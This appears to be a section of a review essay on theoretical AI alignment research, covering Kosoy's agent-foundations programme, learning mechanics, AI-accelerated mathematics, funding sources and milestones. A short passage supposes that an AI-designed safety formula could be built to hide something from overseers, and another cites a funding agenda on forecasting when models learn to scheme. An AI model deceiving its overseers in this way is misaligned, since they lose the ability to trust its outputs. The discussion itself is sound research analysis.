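
### What a delay would be for

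Kosoy did not join MIRI's shift to policy. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says successful regulation would only buy time, and asks "buying us time for what?" On this view, a delay is useful only if theorists make progress during it.

A simple example supports Kosoy. Suppose dangerous AI is nine years away and the theory needs twenty years at the current pace. A five-year delay alone would leave only fourteen years, and doubling the pace of research alone would cut the work to ten years, one more than is available. Doing both would leave fourteen years for ten years of work. A government that arranges a pause without funding research could waste that time.

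Critics of theory-first research argue that during a pause, without new AI systems to study, researchers would fall back on plausible speculation that no experiment would correct. This is a serious objection to a halt that also stopped experiments. It is a weaker objection to a ban on training larger models, because researchers have barely begun to explain existing models.

Kosoy expected dangerous AI to take several more decades, which would leave time to develop a theory even without a pause. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes that forecast look optimistic. Kosoy's argument for spending the time on theory doesn't depend on the forecast, but the chance of finishing the theory in time does.

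Kosoy also says that many of the problems are ready for people to work on in parallel, and that the programme mainly lacks researchers. Suitable candidates are rare because they must be able to prove original theorems and also care about AI safety. But Kosoy's funding request had failed, so at that point the group could not have hired a theorist who applied. A funder could test whether the shortage of researchers or the shortage of money is worse by offering several well-paid posts and seeing who applies.

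### What an unfinished theory is worth

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that even a successful version of MIRI's theory would help. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs Shah's argument in three premises:

1. It is very hard to build something on an imprecise theory when the thing is two or more levels of abstraction above it.
2. Real AI systems are at least two levels above a mathematical theory of agents.
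3. Any such theory will be relatively imprecise.

Software shows why precision matters. An app relies on an operating system, which relies on a processor, which relies on transistors. If each of these four levels behaved as expected 90% of the time, the whole system would do so only 66% of the time. At 99.99% per level, the figure is 99.96%, so an app developer can ignore the transistors.

MIRI's supporters can reply that they hoped a basic understanding of agents would help with many different failures at once, including ones nobody has thought of. They never planned to build AI up from the theory one level at a time. Machine learning practitioners already use probability theory in a similar way, to see why a method makes sense even when they found it by trial and error. The reply is reasonable, but such help is hard to measure, so a funder would struggle to tell whether it was happening.

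Learning mechanics is easier to defend as a research goal. Simon and colleagues accept that building up from solvable networks to large language models will take a long time, but point out that theories of small pieces are already useful. Besides the rules for learning rates, they mention better training algorithms and methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example influenced a model's answer. A company could use data attribution to find the documents that led its model to a false answer. They add that finding the right basic objects can help even people who don't derive their results from them, as the discovery of atoms helped nearly every other science.

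Regulators might use a theory too. Simon and colleagues argue that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly. A MIRI staff member who disagreed with the organisation's change of course wanted it to keep a substantial research effort and draw on Agent Foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards. A regulator could require companies to report a quantity that a theory had shown to matter, though it couldn't do much with a theorem about ideal agents.

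### Decades without success

A common objection is that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found it by now. Simon and colleagues give three answers. Researchers have only recently had large, successful networks to study, and some of the regularities appeared only in the last few years. Many more people now work on the problem, including physicists and neuroscientists. Major sciences have usually taken several decades or more to develop.

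The last answer is weak, because a hopeless search also takes decades. The first is better, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a theory exists and thinks that, if it does, researchers had a 2% chance of finding it each year. After forty years without success, the belief should fall to about 31%. If the chance was only 0.5% a year, because there was so little to study, the belief should fall only to about 45%. Past failure should therefore lower people's hopes, but not by much if the early researchers lacked the evidence they needed. Another twenty years of failure would count for more, now that researchers have the networks to study.

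### Whether AI will do the work first

Simon and colleagues also discuss the prospect that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They reply that theory is useful in the meantime, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can understand.

In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, Anthropic research scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025) gives advice that is hard to reconcile with a patient search for a general theory. He warns scientists against spending two years on a project that they could finish in three days if they started two years later, because the early start would bring the result forward by only three days. He recommends targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, and methods that improve as computing power grows.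 He calls the implication for open-ended exploration "horrifying" but probably true.

Kosoy's programme has two people and no fixed end, which makes it close to what Sohl-Dickstein warns against. Learning mechanics fits Sohl-Dickstein's advice better, because its researchers can use AI to run more experiments. Sohl-Dickstein also urges neuroscientists to study how AI models think, since people are more likely to get good outcomes from a technology they understand. The advice is therefore more about which theoretical projects to choose than about avoiding theory.

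AI can overtake researchers quickly, as mathematics shows. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal models.

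| Rank of problem | Share resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Number resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 47 times |

The solutions were also cheap. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates an average computing cost of $110 each, although one outlier, a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, cost about $2.7 million. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

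Part of the search for a theory of intelligence involves questions that are close to ordinary open problems, with proofs that a computer could check. One example is whether an agent can efficiently learn the environments that Kosoy's candidate language describes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given a model. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. If problems in learning theory are about as hard, a theorist with a list of a hundred could expect about six full solutions for very little money.

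The rest of the search is for the right concepts, and the record in mathematics is less informative about that part. Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, but nobody has a similarly precise statement of what a theory of intelligence should prove. Sadi Carnot's main achievement was to think of the ideal engine, after which his proof took only a few steps. Simon and colleagues' own list of open problems includes what a theory of natural data would look like and how to define the features that networks learn, and an AI can't simply prove an answer to either.

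AI can at least put existing concepts to new uses. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart used the same trick. This is impressive, and much theoretical progress consists of such transfers, but it isn't yet evidence that AI can find a concept nobody has had before.

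Suppose a theory would take ten years, with four spent on finding the right definitions and six on proving things about them. If AI does the proofs fifty times as fast, roughly the speed-up in Binder's table, the six years shrink to about six weeks, but the whole project still takes just over four years. Faster proofs would probably shorten the search for definitions too, because theorists often learn that a definition is bad by failing to prove anything useful with it. With AI, they could test and reject a definition within a day.

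### Whether people would understand the result

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. A certificate can convince people that a theorem is true without helping them see why. A theorist who wants to improve a definition would also want to know which approaches failed, but only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried.

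In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians come to understand the 372 papers, they will do many new things with the ideas in them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, but adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

For some purposes that might be enough. If an AI wrote a formula that predicted which skills a training run would produce, a company could test it on a hundred small runs and use it without knowing why it worked. But if the formula were used for safety and came from the same kind of model it was meant to predict, overseers would have to consider whether the model had designed it to hide something. Small runs might not reveal this, because the formula could be accurate on them and wrong in the cases that mattered. Simon and colleagues' third reply is therefore convincing for safety: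 unless people are willing to let AI police itself, someone has to be able to follow the argument.

### The risk of making AI more dangerous

A theory that explained intelligence might also show people how to build more of it. In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy proposes to reduce this risk by ordering the theoretical problems so that results with direct uses in AI development come as late as possible. Researchers would test the theory only after solving these problems, starting with experiments that would do little harm if the theory were wrong.

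Kosoy argues that theory is still safer than trial and error. Someone who wants to misuse a theorem usually has to turn it into a working system first, while a developer who finds an improvement by experiment already has one. Developers may also foresee a system's dangers more easily if they built it from a theory. Kosoy compares the alternative, making AI more capable first and safe afterwards, to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give viruses new and sometimes dangerous abilities to study them.

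The plan depends on predicting which results will be useful to developers, and scientists often get that wrong. The first reactor started up only four years after the discovery of fission. AI may also be shrinking the safety margin that Kosoy relies on, since a model that helps run a company's experiments can also help turn a theorem into code.

Learning mechanics can't follow Kosoy's order at all, because one of its stated goals is better performance for the same computing power. How much this matters depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. A theory that cut the computing power needed for a given model by 10% would let developers train it about eight weeks earlier, while a 90% cut would let them train it more than three years earlier. If a theory of the kind Kelly wants showed that developers had reached only 1% of what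 is physically possible, it would be extremely valuable to companies, and publishing how to close the gap could be extremely dangerous.

Funders can lower the risk by preferring questions about when models fail over questions about how to train them more cheaply. But the two overlap, because a developer who knows why a model fails will usually try to fix the problem and sell the improved model.

### Who pays for the work

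The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs one of the larger funds, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. The first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications. These covered many subjects besides theory, but alignment research as a whole appears to have more willing researchers than grants.

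One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on, and this algorithm might make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

The institute's research agenda also covers learning theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for ways to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that developers can step in before it does harm and before they have paid for the whole training run. It also includes Kosoy's problem of finding a simplicity prior that an agent could use efficiently. The institute is sensible to support both the study of real networks and the theory of ideal agents, since nobody knows which will be more useful.

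Kosoy's group has received money from ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, and MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund have supported Kosoy directly. Physicists who study learning have their own institutions, including a collaboration named after the Simons Foundation and an AI institute of the US National Science Foundation. The safety side of the field is still small. *Theory*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, lists 65 papers in nine theoretical programmes, including ten papers in agent foundations and six in Kosoy's programme.

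### When to continue and when to stop

Under Kosoy's plan, researchers return to the theory whenever a test reveals a problem, but the plan includes no criterion for giving up. Kosoy answers doubts that the theory is possible by saying that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying anything else. That justifies starting, but a funder also needs a way to tell when the attempt has been serious enough.

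Simon and colleagues expect a theory to settle their ten open problems within a decade, so readers can check their progress in 2036. Several problems on the various lists would make good milestones:

- Theorists predict the exponents of scaling laws for several realistic kinds of data and network, and publish the predictions before anyone trains the models.
- A solvable model explains something useful about reinforcement learning.
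- Theorists calculate a limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further, and experiments confirm the limit.
- Someone proves that an agent can efficiently learn environments in a language rich enough to describe more than toy problems.

The first three should also have to forecast more accurately than a fitted curve, since developers can already fit one. Suppose a theory and a curve each forecast the results of ten independent training runs, and the theory is closer in at least nine. If the two were equally good, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Researchers could run this test on small models every year. A theory that repeatedly did worse than the curve would be a poor use of money even if its equations were correct.

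The fourth milestone needs a different test because no experiment addresses it directly. A proof that efficient learning is impossible for every language of the kind Kosoy wants would be a good reason to stop that line of work before 2036. Searching for such a proof is now cheap with AI, so a funder could pay for attempts to prove and to disprove the conjecture at the same time.
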